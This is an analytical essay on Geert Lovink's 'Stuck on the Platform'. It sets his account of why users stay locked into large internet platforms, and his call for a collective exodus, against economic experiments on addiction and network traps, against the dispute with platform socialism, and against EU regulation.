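# Geert Lovink's "Stuck on the Platform" and the call to reclaim the internet

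## The book, its author and the change from networks to platforms

*Stuck on the Platform: Reclaiming the Internet* (2022) is a book of essays by the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink about people who keep using a few very large internet services every day even though they dislike them. The essays cover 2019 to 2021, which Lovink calls the Brexit-Trump-Covid period. During this time, the pandemic pushed work, teaching and friendship onto Zoom, Facebook and similar services. Lovink asks why internet use kept growing through one scandal after another, and how people might leave these services together.

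Lovink was born in Amsterdam in 1959 and came to the internet from the city's squatters' movement. In the *Extinction Internet Interview with Geert Lovink by Carlos Scolari* (2023), he recalls writing his 1983 master's thesis with Eveline Lubbers about *bluf!*, the squatters' weekly they had helped to found. He then spent about twenty years outside the universities, nine of them unemployed, working with free radio stations, printing presses and small publishers. In 1995 he and Pit Schultz proposed nettime, a mailing list where artists, activists and theorists argued about the internet at length. After a doctorate in Australia, he founded the Institute of Network Cultures in 2004, a small research centre inside the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. The arrangement gave him independence, and in return he accepted having no academic research grants or doctoral students. In December 2021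 the University of Amsterdam made him a professor for one day a week. He therefore knows the history he tells from having taken part in it, and has a stake in its outcome.

Lovink counts the book as the seventh volume of his chronicles of internet criticism. The series appears to begin with *Dark Fiber* (2002) and *My First Recession* (2003), followed by *Zero Comments* (2007), *Networks Without a Cause* (2012), *Social Media Abyss* (2016) and *Sad by Design* (2019). That count leaves out *Uncanny Networks* (2002), a book of interviews, and *Organization after Social Media* (2018), which he wrote with Ned Rossiter. The Amsterdam publisher Valiz released the 240-page English edition in April 2022. The German edition, *In der Plattformfalle*, followed in August and is free to read under an open licence. Italian and Spanish translations have also appeared, and Lovink announced a Turkish one.

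### The essays and their form

Between an introduction and a conclusion stand eight essays:

- "The Anatomy of Zoom Fatigue", on why video meetings wore people out, and why they should become the exception again.
- "Requiem for the Network", on how platforms displaced networks.
- "Exhaustion of the Networked Psyche", on mental fatigue and heightened sensitivity online.
- "Stuck on the Platform", on regression, Lovink's term for a retreat into habit and resentment.
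- "Minima Digitalia", a title that echoes *Minima Moralia*, Theodor Adorno's book of aphorisms, on digital life.
- "Delete Your Profile, Not People", on cancel culture, the public shaming and shunning of individuals online.
- "Crypto-Art Annotations", on art that people trade as blockchain tokens, with findings from MoneyLab, the Institute's research network on ways for artists to earn money online.
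- "Principles of Stacktivism", on activism that works across several technical layers of the internet.

The conclusion is titled "Reconfiguring the Techno-Social". Lovink uses "techno-social" to describe social life and technical systems as one thing, because each shapes the other.

Five of the book's eight essays had appeared before in some form. According to the acknowledgements in *In der Plattformfalle*, the online magazine Eurozine first ran the essays on Zoom, the networked psyche and cancel culture. The journal *tripleC* published an early version of the one on stacktivism, and "Requiem for the Network" came out in a volume for the 2020 edition of transmediale, a Berlin festival of art and digital culture. Most of the writing dates from the pandemic, but Lovink wrote "Requiem" in the summer of 2019, so lockdown did not influence its diagnosis.

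"Stuck on the Platform" is closer to a collection of aphorisms, jokes, rhetorical questions and borrowed remarks than to a treatise. Its introduction opens with ten one-line quotations, from Rosa Luxemburg to anonymous Twitter accounts, and the prose that follows is similarly fragmented. Lovink often makes a claim in one paragraph, gives part of the reason for it two pages later, and leaves the rest to a friend's email. His arguments therefore need reconstruction, which inevitably makes them look tidier than they are in the book. His own position can also be hard to identify, since a sentence such as "Small is trivial" may be a finding, a complaint or a parody of someone else's opinion.

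### Platform and network

A platform is a large, privately owned online service that users, advertisers and other businesses depend on, and whose owner sets the rules. Plantin's *Review essay the platform society* summarises the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's argument that platforms present themselves as mere conduits even though they choose what appears on them. An essay on the site Making & Breaking adds that many platform owners also trade in the markets they run, so they set the rules for their own competitors.

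Lovink uses "network" to mean a web of ties without a single owner, looser and smaller than a platform. People call Facebook a social network, but in Lovink's terms it is a platform with networks inside it.

Two hundred people in one neighbourhood who want to keep in touch could set up a mailing list. A volunteer runs the software on a rented or borrowed server, the moderators and members settle the rules among themselves, and every member receives every message. Anyone who leaves keeps the messages they have received and the addresses of the people who wrote them. If the host shuts down or turns hostile, the moderators copy the file of addresses to another server and continue the list there. The nettime mailing list has done this many times, moving through hosts in Berlin, Amsterdam and elsewhere.

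The same two hundred people could open a Facebook group in five minutes. Meta, Facebook's parent company, would own the software, the servers and the accounts. The administrators can write house rules, but only within Meta's rules, and Meta decides how to rank posts, where to put advertisements and whether the group may exist. A member who leaves can download a copy of her own posts, but she cannot take the other members' posts or a dependable way to contact those members. The administrators cannot move the group to a competitor.

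The contrast between networks and platforms needs some qualifying. Somebody always holds the password to a mailing list, and Lovink cites Nathan Schneider in a footnote on the "implicit feudalism" of mailing lists, software projects and Wikipedia, where coordinators tend to hold their positions for life. A badly run list can be less democratic than a well-run Facebook group. Lists are also no longer independent of the platforms. Lovink complained to Scolari that Google treats anyone who runs a list with Gmail addresses on it as a spammer. A firmer difference is that the members of a list can leave its host together and remain a group.

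### "Requiem for the Network"

Lovink's *Requiem for the Network* (2020) explains how networks gave way to platforms. After the Cold War, he recalls, activists built networks as alternatives to trade unions and political parties that were losing influence. They expected a kind of natural law to keep networks small. A network that grew too big would fall apart, regroup, and copy its structure at a higher level, producing a network of networks.

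In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the number of internet users shot up, and the new users flocked to the same few websites. Lovink sees the idea of the scale-free network as the conceptual turning point. In such a network, the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as a power of k. If the exponent is 2, nodes with ten times as many links are a hundred times rarer. Most nodes have a few links, a handful have an enormous number, and growth has no fixed limit. Lovink writes that it was a small step from there to the platform, although Gillespie did not set out the first rules of the platform economy until about 2010.

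The step from hub to platform is larger than Lovink allows. A power law describes how links concentrate on certain nodes, but not who owns those nodes. Wikipedia is one of the most heavily linked sites in the world, yet a non-profit foundation runs it. A platform also requires ownership and enclosure, which Lovink discusses elsewhere in the essay. Silicon Valley companies, backed by venture capital, used networks to grow. They copied people's address books, mapped who knew whom, and then replaced the loose structure with profiles and measurable interactions with "friends" and products. The networks survived as raw material for the platforms, or as Lovink puts it, "the content of the platform is the network". He is adapting the idea of remediation from the media scholars Jay David Bolter and Richard Grusin, in which a new medium takes up an older one as its content. The formula also implies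 a weakness in the platforms, since a list of dead or fake friends is worth nothing to the owner.

Lovink thinks people mainly lost practice in running things. A network exists only as long as its members set it up, maintain it and look after one another, whereas a platform comes ready-made. Networks also started easily, went quiet, split and started again elsewhere, which he connects with Hannah Arendt's thought about the energy that a new beginning releases. On a platform, constant updates replace that rhythm, and people spend their energy catching up. The writer Jenny Odell told him that she sees things get done in group chats and meetings, where people know each other and have come for a purpose. On social media, the same people have to package their remarks for strangers. The loss was also material, since activist scenes used to own bookshops, print shops, pirate radio stations and servers.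 Citing interviews by the Austrian researcher Raimund Minichbauer, Lovink reports that by 2018 most autonomous groups and social centres were announcing their events on Facebook.

Lovink's evidence for this is mostly correspondence. In July and August 2019 he wrote to about ten activists, artists and researchers, largely people from his own world, and printed their answers. The answers are good evidence of a mood in that circle, but they cannot show how many networks disappeared, or when. Some of his correspondents did not share the mood. Niels ten Oever, a researcher on data activism, thought networks were alive and did best underground. The critic Brian Holmes, a nettime member for over two decades, believed that people still live in networked societies. He put part of the blame on theorists, himself included, who had assumed that free software would be enough for self-organisation. Lovink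 also writes that the term "network" is missing from recent books on the internet, among them Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism*. This is weaker evidence, because Srnicek's explanation of why platforms grow relies on network effects.

Lovink is frank about the faults of networks. They have no formal membership, so nobody has to do anything, and no formal offices, so the most active people gain power that nobody granted them. In the longer original on his blog, Lovink wrote that the vagueness and non-commitment of their members "killed" networks and that platforms did the rest. The edited text has "almost killed", and the German edition follows it. This small change matters because it implies that platforms destroyed networks that still functioned, rather than replacing ones that had already failed. Lovink's remedy, which he had been developing with Rossiter since 2005, is the "organized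 network", a small and dedicated online group with strong ties and a definite task. He admits that they deliberately left out how such groups could grow.

In transmediale's *What Was the Network?* (2020), a conversation from August 2019, Lovink says that he was in two minds about writing a requiem and that his working title had been "Network Renaissance". The media scholar Clemens Apprich objected that platforms still run on network logic, because they extract value from connections and their recommendation systems assume that you will like what people similar to you like. Lovink more or less conceded, saying that many people hesitate to call the network dead "because it's so obviously not". A critic for MAP Magazine also doubted the festival's claim that networks had lost their mass appeal. Apprich's objection refutes the essay's opening line about an age of "network extinction", but not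 the narrower claim on which the rest of the book depends, that groups which own and govern their own means of communication have become marginal.

### Did users simply prefer platforms?

A more awkward possibility is that networks lost to platforms fairly. Platforms were bigger and easier to use, everyone's friends were there, and most people did not want to run a server. This objection is supported by Lovink's chronology, in which users crowd onto the same websites years before the platform economy takes shape, when they could still easily have gone elsewhere. One of his correspondents, the Milanese precarity theorist Alex Foti, argued that online platforms are the only way for a movement to gain members and power quickly. Sandeep Mertia wrote to Lovink from Delhi about people who organise local meal deliveries through WhatsApp and so compete with the big delivery apps. Mertia thought most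 of them probably do not care about decentralisation as such.

In the book's introduction, Lovink concedes much of this. He asks for an honest discussion of the social need for size that drives everyone to a single product, and observes that ordinary users are too busy to question the arrangement. He writes that the wish for compatible global exchange "is simply too great" (translated from the German).

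Lovink could reply that the contest was unequal, because investors hoping for a monopoly paid for years of free and polished service, while volunteers ran the alternatives in their spare time. He could also reply that global exchange does not require a single owner. Email connects billions of people through shared protocols, and no company owns it. But email is also a discouraging example, since so many people have handed the tedious parts, such as storage and spam filtering, to Google that Google can now make it hard to run independent mailing lists. Somebody has to do that work, and "Requiem" says little about who would do it for a billion people.

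A preference for scale and ease probably explains why most people joined the platforms, and Lovink has no figures that show otherwise. It explains less well why they stay. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 to see friends' photographs was not agreeing to the service it had become by 2020, and by then leaving meant losing touch with those friends.

The book is about that later situation. Lovink argues that people stay on platforms they have come to dislike because they are dependent on them, used to them and have nowhere else to go, and that neither further exposure of the companies nor individuals deleting their accounts will free them. According to the publisher's summary, which InCom-UAB reproduces, the way out is collective and political, with users leaving together, the monopolies broken up and the internet rebuilt as public infrastructure.

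## Why users stay: lock-in, regression and the pandemic

In the book's introduction, Lovink argues roughly that people know the large platforms are bad for them but stay because of addiction, social conformity and the wish to reach everyone in one place. He supports the claim that users know this with Faine Greenwood's comparison of Facebook to a cigarette company, whose customers mostly know that the product is bad for them but find it very hard to quit. Since none of the reasons for staying is a lack of information, he expects further exposés, media literacy courses and digital detoxes to change little. His doubts about such remedies predate the book. In *Distraction and its discontents*, an essay from before the pandemic, he argued that escaping permanent distraction would take collective action rather than willpower.

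Lovink's argument depends on users knowing what is happening to them, but he is inconsistent about whether they do. Later in the same introduction, he cites the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's view that subjugated people are unaware of their subjugation. His essay on cancel culture opens with a line, credited to Dostoyevsky, about a prisoner who never finds out that he is in prison. If users are that unaware, exposés could still do some good. Survey answers suggest that the public is more divided than either view implies. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of some 1,900 American adults wanted to cut their smartphone use by more than a fifth. About 42 per cent wanted no change, and only 19 per cent thought the phone made their lives worse.

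### Lock-in and addiction

Lovink tends to conflate lock-in with addiction. Users are locked in when leaving a service has such large drawbacks that they stay even when they would prefer another. Allcott and colleagues use the economists' definition of addiction, which combines habit formation with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people plan to use less and then fail to follow the plan. Lock-in and addiction can occur separately, since someone with perfect self-control can be locked in, and someone can be addicted to an app on which they know nobody.

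Suppose that ten friends use a large platform. Being able to reach one other friend is worth 3 points a week to each of them, so nine friends are worth 27. Advertising, tracking and wasted evenings cost each person 10 points, which leaves 17. A small rival service has none of these nuisances but takes some upkeep, at a cost of 2 points. If all ten moved there, each would have 25 points, 8 more than now. A friend who moves alone reaches nobody and ends up with −2, which is 19 points worse than staying. If nobody uses both services, the choice for each person depends on how many of the others have gone:

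| Friends who have already left | Points for staying | Points for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | −10 | 25 |

Once four friends have left, the fifth does better by following, and so does everyone after that. The difficulty is getting the first four to leave. Even five friends who leave together have only 10 points each, and it takes eight leaving before those who left are better off than at the start. All ten can therefore stay even if they all know these numbers.

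Nobody in this example is addicted, but one of the ten, Anna, might intend to spend twenty minutes a night on the platform and regularly spend ninety. A time limit on her phone would help her but not the other nine. Moving the whole group to a new service would end the lock-in, but if that service also has an endless feed, Anna will still spend longer on it than she intends. Lock-in requires coordination or services that can exchange messages with one another, while addiction requires tools that help people keep to their own plans or limits on the features that tempt them.

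Some parents do coordinate in this way. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when pupils are about fourteen. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed it, so no family has to go first. More than 145,000 families have joined.

### Experiments on the trap and the habit

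Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for something close to the ten friends' problem in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). The figures are in their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a random sum and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. They then repeated the question, but told students that all the other participants on campus would be asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants on their campus, themselves included, deactivate at the same time.

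Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. When other students might leave too, the averages fell to $39 and $37. The same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok shut down for everyone, and $6 to have Instagram shut down. Students without accounts were even more in favour of a shutdown, and 83 per cent of those not on TikTok would have paid something to be rid of it. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

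The result supports Lovink, but unevenly. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app, so the average does not reflect the majority. Answers to a plain survey question also reversed the order of the two apps, with 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users saying they would prefer a world without the platform. The participants were students, and other age groups may differ. The experiment shows that many would welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus, but it did not offer them a rival service, so it does not show that they would move to one.

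Of the users who stayed despite wishing the app gone, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. That fits Lovink's "social conformism" better than his wish for global exchange, since these students were worried about their own circle. The small drop from $55 to $39 is discouraging for anyone planning to leave, because a platform keeps most of its hold on the remaining users after some have left.

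*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a theoretical model of "bad networks" that doesn't rely on addiction to explain why users stay. The model, by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, has a few "instigators" who join early because they gain status, and "resistors" who dislike the platform but follow when staying away becomes too lonely. A tax equal to the harm each user causes may fail to break up the network, because one person's departure barely changes its size. Breaking it up could take a much higher tax or a ban. The model shows that a harmful platform could keep users without addiction, but it doesn't show that real users aren't addicted.

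To measure the addiction, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which is a sign of habit. Another group received an optional tool for setting daily limits. In that group, 89 per cent used the tool, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay for the tool, which suggests that they expected their self-control to fail. The researchers estimate from these results that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31 per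 cent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

Lovink is right that "addiction is real", at least in the economists' sense, but it explains less than a third of the time people spend. The excess was under ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over a hundred minutes for 13 per cent. The sample was not representative, although reweighting it to match the American population made the estimate larger. The data come from the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every platform.

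Lovink's dismissal of detox looks too sweeping. Limits that people set for themselves reduce overuse when someone guides them through the setup. But people who spend 22 minutes less a day on Facebook are still on Facebook, and a timer doesn't address the reason a student stays if that reason is that everyone else does. Overuse and this social lock-in can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's compulsive posting makes the platform harder for friends to avoid, and those friends then form habits of their own.

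### Regression and the exhausted psyche

Lock-in explains why people stay, and Lovink uses the term regression for what staying does to them. They retreat into habit, resentment and passivity when they see no way forward. Like Alcoholics Anonymous, Lovink begins with an admission of powerlessness. People who cannot leave become "furious at others about our own inability to change". Their anger at other users flares up with each new scandal and dies down without changing anything, and they go back to scrolling.

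The title essay opens with Lovink's observation that many students now dream of founding their own platform, a less obvious symptom of lock-in. He asks why anyone would work at becoming an influencer when they could own the place where influencers compete and make everyone else play by their rules. He calls this platform fetishism. The students understand well how platforms work, but the only escape they can picture is to become an owner.

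Regression is the least tested part of Lovink's diagnosis. He mentions the opposing view, that resentment is part of being human and has nothing to do with the design of the internet, but answers only that he is convinced otherwise. Lock-in would keep the ten friends on the platform whether they were calm or furious. Regression adds the claim that long confinement wears down people's ability to organise a way out, which would make collective departure harder the longer it is put off. Neither the introduction nor the opening of the title essay offers evidence beyond observation and quotation.

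"Exhaustion of the Networked Psyche" tries to explain how that ability wears down. The first version, *Notes on the networked psyche* (2020), dates from January of that year, so the diagnosis again predates lockdown. In the book version, Lovink draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, to whose memory he dedicates the book. Stiegler compared internet users with nineteenth-century artisans, who lost their skills when factories moved the knowledge into machines. Users now hand over their memory and judgement in the same way, and with them the ability to theorise about their own situation.

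Lovink also describes how the exhaustion builds up. At first, people could be silly, flirtatious and aggressive all at once on the internet, and forget it afterwards. Then they noticed that the platforms had stored everything, and that their loves and rages had become data sets held by someone else. In Briganti (2021), *Interview with Geert Lovink by Annarita Briganti*, he describes the everyday form of this exhaustion as a flat feeling after a long round of Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and back to Twitter.

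Measured effects on mood are smaller than this language suggests. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, paying people to cut their use raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, which supports what the essay says about attention more than what it says about despair. Still, the participants cut back for only a few weeks while their friends stayed online, so the experiment could not detect any harm that comes from everyone being there.

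In the essay, Lovink defines technical freedom as the ability to put a device aside and switch it off. A page later he writes that we only pretend to have this freedom, and that withdrawal from the algorithms is not an option. This is hard to reconcile with the book's closing call for exodus, unless he means that nobody can withdraw alone.

### Zoom fatigue

For *The anatomy of Zoom fatigue*, from November 2020, Lovink spent several months collecting tweets, articles and emails from teachers, designers and artists about why video meetings wore them out. One reason is that calls take so much attention. The brain works to replace missing gestures and eye contact, the sound arrives compressed into a single channel, and people keep scanning the screen to check that they are still connected. In a meeting room they could let their minds wander unnoticed, but on camera they have to look attentive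 while they daydream. Lovink told Íñigo (2021), in *Social media are not the new smoking*, that video calls had not yet become a background medium like radio, and so took up all of a person's attention.

Video calls also show people their own faces. Lovink draws on the writer L.M. Sacasas, who compares a video call to a conversation in which each speaker has a private mirror. People watch themselves as well as the others, and adjust the angle of their heads while trying to listen. Minka Stoyanova, who taught programming on Zoom for twenty hours a week, described it as a hall of mirrors.

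Lovink thinks the deeper cause is work. Zoom multiplied meetings and filled the time that people had kept for writing, thinking and friends. After a day of calls, the designer Silvio Lorusso avoided calling the people he liked. Employers could sell their offices and keep discontented staff apart. Iveta Hajdakova, a researcher in London, told Lovink that her colleagues at first imitated the office they remembered, but as the memory faded she no longer knew what they were imitating. She started posting more on social media to feel like a person again. Her account is the best evidence in the essay for Lovink's wider argument, because exhaustion with one platform led her to use others more.

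In March 2020 a video call was one option among several. Within weeks, salaries depended on it, and some students received no grades unless their cameras were on. The most popular advice was to make fewer video calls, "as though that's an option". In a later version of the essay, Lovink writes that video calling went "from a global experiment to a foregone conclusion". This lock-in differs from the ten friends' problem because the university chose Zoom, so a student cannot leave even if all her friends agree to. That makes escape easier in one respect, since a single decision by the university could release thousands of people at once.

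Lovink collected his evidence on fatigue during the pandemic, so he cannot separate the strain of video calls from the strain of everything else that year. He partly acknowledges this when he writes "It is the waiting that tires us out" and quotes a headline according to which people were really mourning their old lives. Even if lockdown caused much of the fatigue, his point about dependency would stand, because people who stopped finding Zoom tiring after lockdown would have one less reason to ask whether they still needed it.

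### Cancel culture and techno-feudalism

In an August 2020 essay on cancel culture, Lovink argues that American writers, academics and artists are "de facto locked-in" to social media because their income depends on their reputation, and their reputation depends on having followers. They cannot imagine a debate outside social media, which is why a wave of unfollowing frightens them so much. He treats cancellation itself largely as an effect of software, because platforms offer no way to vote someone down and users who object to a person can only delete them.

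The economic point is plausible and adds to the ten friends' problem, because a journalist who leaves Twitter loses an audience that took years to build and cannot rebuild it by persuading nine people to move. But Lovink gives no figures for how much income depends on followers, and "cannot imagine" is too strong, since his own first footnote quotes an open letter on the subject that a group of writers published in *Harper's*, a magazine founded in 1850.

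Lovink also compares this dependence to feudalism. Following Yanis Varoufakis and Jodi Dean, he uses the term "techno-feudalism" for a condition in which users cannot freely leave, much as serfs could not leave their lord's land. The platform's owner resembles a lord more than a merchant because he lives off controlling the place where others work and trade. The security expert Bruce Schneier adds that users give up their independence for protection, moving into the company's fortress to be safe from bandits. The comparison describes users' dependence well but overstates the force that keeps them there. Law and violence tied serfs to the land, whereas anyone can close an Instagram account, though they lose touch with the people on it.

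### The critihype objection

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "critihype" for criticism that accepts and inflates the industry's claims about its own power. A company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, and the critic repeats the claim as a warning. Lovink reports that Vinsel's examples include the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, which Vinsel thinks overstate how far social media firms can directly influence our thoughts and offer "near-zero evidence for it".

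Lovink introduces Vinsel as an ally who takes Lovink's own complaint about gloomy technology writing further. Lovink then replies that doom scrolling, unconscious liking habits and selfie culture are "social-psychological facts", and that evidence of manipulation keeps growing.

That reply leaves most of the objection unanswered. Vinsel doubts that the firms control what people think, and people scrolling longer than they mean to does not show that the firms have such control. It also does not show that a company's designers caused the compulsive use. Allcott and colleagues found substantial overuse, but they did not vary the design of the apps, so they cannot say how much of it comes from infinite scroll rather than boredom.

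There is some evidence that platform design affects users. Donaldson reports that Instagram experimented with hiding public "like" counts between 2019 and 2021, and that research found this reduced loneliness and negative feeling among users. The company made the change optional. In March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their services negligently, and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become hooked as a child. The companies said they would appeal. A design that makes people lonelier or keeps them scrolling is serious, but it falls far short of controlling their thoughts. Lovink sometimes comes close to claiming such control, as when he writes in the cancel culture essay that behavioural scientists work for the platforms "to produce human emotions such as sadness, anger and depression".

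He could have given a better answer, lock-in, which doesn't require power over anyone's mind. Even if Facebook's advertising were useless and its algorithms clumsy, each of the ten friends would still have too much to lose by leaving first.

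## The programme: prevention, exodus and public infrastructure

Lovink wants people to stop harmful technologies before they take hold, to leave the dominant platforms together, and to rebuild the internet as public infrastructure. In the book's conclusion, he rules out platform "governance", by which he means regulation, as a workable short-term strategy. This includes laws that would make leaving easier, an obvious remedy if lock-in keeps people on the platforms.

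### The case against regulation

Lovink writes that lawyers and NGOs have been unable to contain the platforms despite years of well-meant effort, and that Western states lack the will to dismantle or close them. The people who regulate Google also use Gmail, Google Docs and Google's data centres. Here he cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato and colleagues, who warned that states may lose their independence as regulators if large technology firms run the digital transformation of the public sector.

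His main example of weak results is Stop Hate for Profit, a 2020 campaign in which companies paused their advertising on Facebook. Lovink thinks it made the companies look righteous and was otherwise mostly symbolic. Because the campaign was a boycott, its failure is better evidence against voluntary pressure than against law. His point about regulators is stronger, though their dependence has not stopped them from acting. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software. Lovink could answer that Android is still on most of the world's phones.

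The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which became law after he wrote the conclusion, is a better test because part of it addresses lock-in directly. Since March 2024, it has obliged Meta to let smaller messaging services in Europe connect to WhatsApp if they ask. In the example of the ten friends, someone who moved alone to a service that could still reach the other nine would have 25 points instead of 17, so nobody would need to wait for the others. But Meta did not announce the first two services to connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, until November 2025, twenty months later. Both are tiny, and WhatsApp users have to switch the option on before people on other services can reach them. The rule also covers only messaging, not the feeds of Facebook or Instagram.

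This slow start fits Lovink's claim in the *Interview with Geert Lovink by Teresa Numerico for Il Manifesto* (2023) that EU regulation "will come too late as it only addresses yesterday's problems". He wanted redesign instead. But the Act makes regulation and redesign harder to separate, since Meta redesigned WhatsApp to comply with it.

### Prevention

Lovink uses "prevention" to mean stopping an inherently harmful technology from becoming established, rather than regulating it afterwards. He suggests that consumers could boycott the "smart" refrigerator that reports to the supermarket, and asks about a sudden demand for analogue cars. He also asks where to find repairable phones, apps that destroy themselves, and a device so simple and stable that it never needs an upgrade. New services could also avoid collecting data, which he prefers to protecting data once a company has it.

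In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, who researches the social effects of artificial intelligence, asks whether there are places where nobody should use AI because it undermines justice. Lovink takes her question as a model for prevention in general. He argues that tools that serve capital, the military and the police are not neutral calculating machines, and that nobody should assume they also suit schools and hospitals.

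Buyers can refuse a refrigerator on their own, but Crawford's question requires an authority with the power to refuse, such as a school board or a parliament. An authority that does so is regulating, only earlier than usual. Since February 2025, for instance, EU law has prohibited employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lovink therefore seems to object to rules that arrive late and leave the technology in place, rather than to regulation itself.

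Early rules are hard to justify because the evidence of harm is weakest when a technology is easiest to stop. In 2004, when Facebook was a directory for Harvard students, a ban would have looked absurd. Prevention also does little for people who are already on the platforms.

### Exodus

Lovink's answer for those people is exodus. He is uneasy about the word's biblical overtones but likes its sense of movement. He describes two quite different ways users might leave.

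Lovink thinks people are more likely to leave platforms by forgetting about them. Once people turn off notifications, an app stops catching their attention, and most users are too busy to follow complicated instructions for closing an account. He expects "abandoned apps, forgotten passwords, lost phones" (translated from the German). But he also calls on people to leave deliberately, by deleting their whole profile and not just certain "friends". He says they should also reclaim the platforms' contacts, databases and algorithms, because users supplied the data.

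Users can forget a platform without coordinating, but this does not lead to a public internet, since someone bored with Facebook may drift to TikTok. No user can reclaim the data alone, and a company will not give up its algorithms unless a court or legislature forces it to.

Lovink insists that exodus is not utopian, because millions of people have done it before. They left behind ghost towns such as GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages, and the Dutch social network Hyves, and then forgot how they had done it. What happened to MySpace, he writes, could one day happen to Facebook and Google. These cases show that network effects can run in reverse, but they are less encouraging about people moving to smaller services, as Lovink wants. Hyves lost its users to Facebook, a bigger service that their friends were already joining.

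Another of his precedents is wrong. He writes that Rosa Parks "got off the bus and many followed her" (translated from the German) to show that a mass departure needs someone to start it. Parks kept her seat, and the police arrested her. The Montgomery bus boycott that followed lasted more than a year, partly because its organisers ran a car pool that got people to work. What happened fits Lovink's programme better than his version does, since he also says that refusal and alternatives must support each other.

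He sees four options for people who want to act:

- They can fight on the platforms themselves, which is roughly the status quo.
- They can promote existing alternatives, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo or Jitsi, free software for video calls.
- They can ignore the platforms and build something else. Lovink's example is the circle around Varia, a Dutch collective that concentrates on Mastodon and similar federated services, which run on many independent servers and exchange messages through a shared protocol.
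- They can organise offline.

The Varia option also includes Discord and Telegram, although both are platforms by the book's standard. Even people trying to leave platforms find it hard to do without them.

Lovink draws on the American artist Ben Grosser for the values of a new internet, which Grosser lists in *Planning the Exodus from Platform Realism* (2021) as slow, less, public and decoy. "Decoy" projects enter the platforms and help users turn away from them. "Less" means an "anti-scale, anti-more agenda", which is hard to reconcile with Lovink's question of how a prototype could grow to serve billions. In a footnote, Lovink includes an objection from the media scholar Michael Dieter, who worried that in online discussions "less" had come to look like less theory and less ambition.

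Lovink admits that the artists and programmers who moved to alternatives in the 2010s never solved the chicken-and-egg problem. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Geert Lovink about Platform Brutality* (2026), he says people will leave together only "during a period of shock".

### The dispute with platform socialism

The political theorist James Muldoon would keep digital platforms but change who owns and runs them. In *Platform Socialism* (2022), he argues that critics should ask about "power, ownership and control" instead of concentrating on "privacy, data and size". He wants social ownership of digital assets and democratic control of the systems that govern people's digital lives. Ownership would take many forms, because the assets range from local courier services to data centres worth billions. He would not hand everything to the state, which might create a new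 bureaucracy, or to workers alone, which would leave out people without full-time paid jobs. Workers, users and local communities would share in governing each platform. Muldoon also separates ownership from governance, so that a small community could control a service whose infrastructure it could not afford.

Muldoon's strategy is to resist, regulate and "recode" the existing platforms. Activists and unions would fight immediate harms, states would enforce and strengthen the law, and co-operative alternatives would grow until they could replace the companies. He thinks each of these efforts would help the others; stronger regulation, for example, would give workers more bargaining power.

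Lovink answers in one sentence and a footnote. He writes, "Platform socialism should abolish the platform instead of willingly accepting it" (translated from the German). In the footnote, he cites the publisher's web page for Muldoon's book and doubts that anyone can reclaim the emancipatory possibilities of platforms.

The dispute is partly about words. If a platform is by definition privately owned, a service that its users own and govern is not a platform. But the disagreement is also substantive, because much of what Lovink dislikes does not depend on who owns the service. A co-operative Facebook could still have profiles, ranked feeds and likes, and it could still lock people in, since users would be just as afraid of losing touch with their friends. Muldoon's emphasis on ownership does not solve this, although shared control would let members vote to connect their service to others.

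Muldoon has a better answer than Lovink on money and power. He proposes putting platform profits into public wealth funds that would invest in new infrastructure, and he gives the state a role. Lovink does neither, but he moves closer to Muldoon when he gets specific. His roadmap calls for socialising data centres and cables, and in the interview with Numerico he also raised "the socialization of Google, Meta".

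### Stacktivism

Engineers use "stack" for the layers of technology that make up the internet, each of which depends on the ones below. Users of a social media app see only the interface, which relies on the application and its data, the protocols that let computers exchange messages, and the data centres and cables that carry the traffic. A group can replace one layer and still depend on the others. A neighbourhood that moves from Facebook to its own Mastodon server has changed the application, but if it rents the server from Amazon, it still depends on a large technology company.

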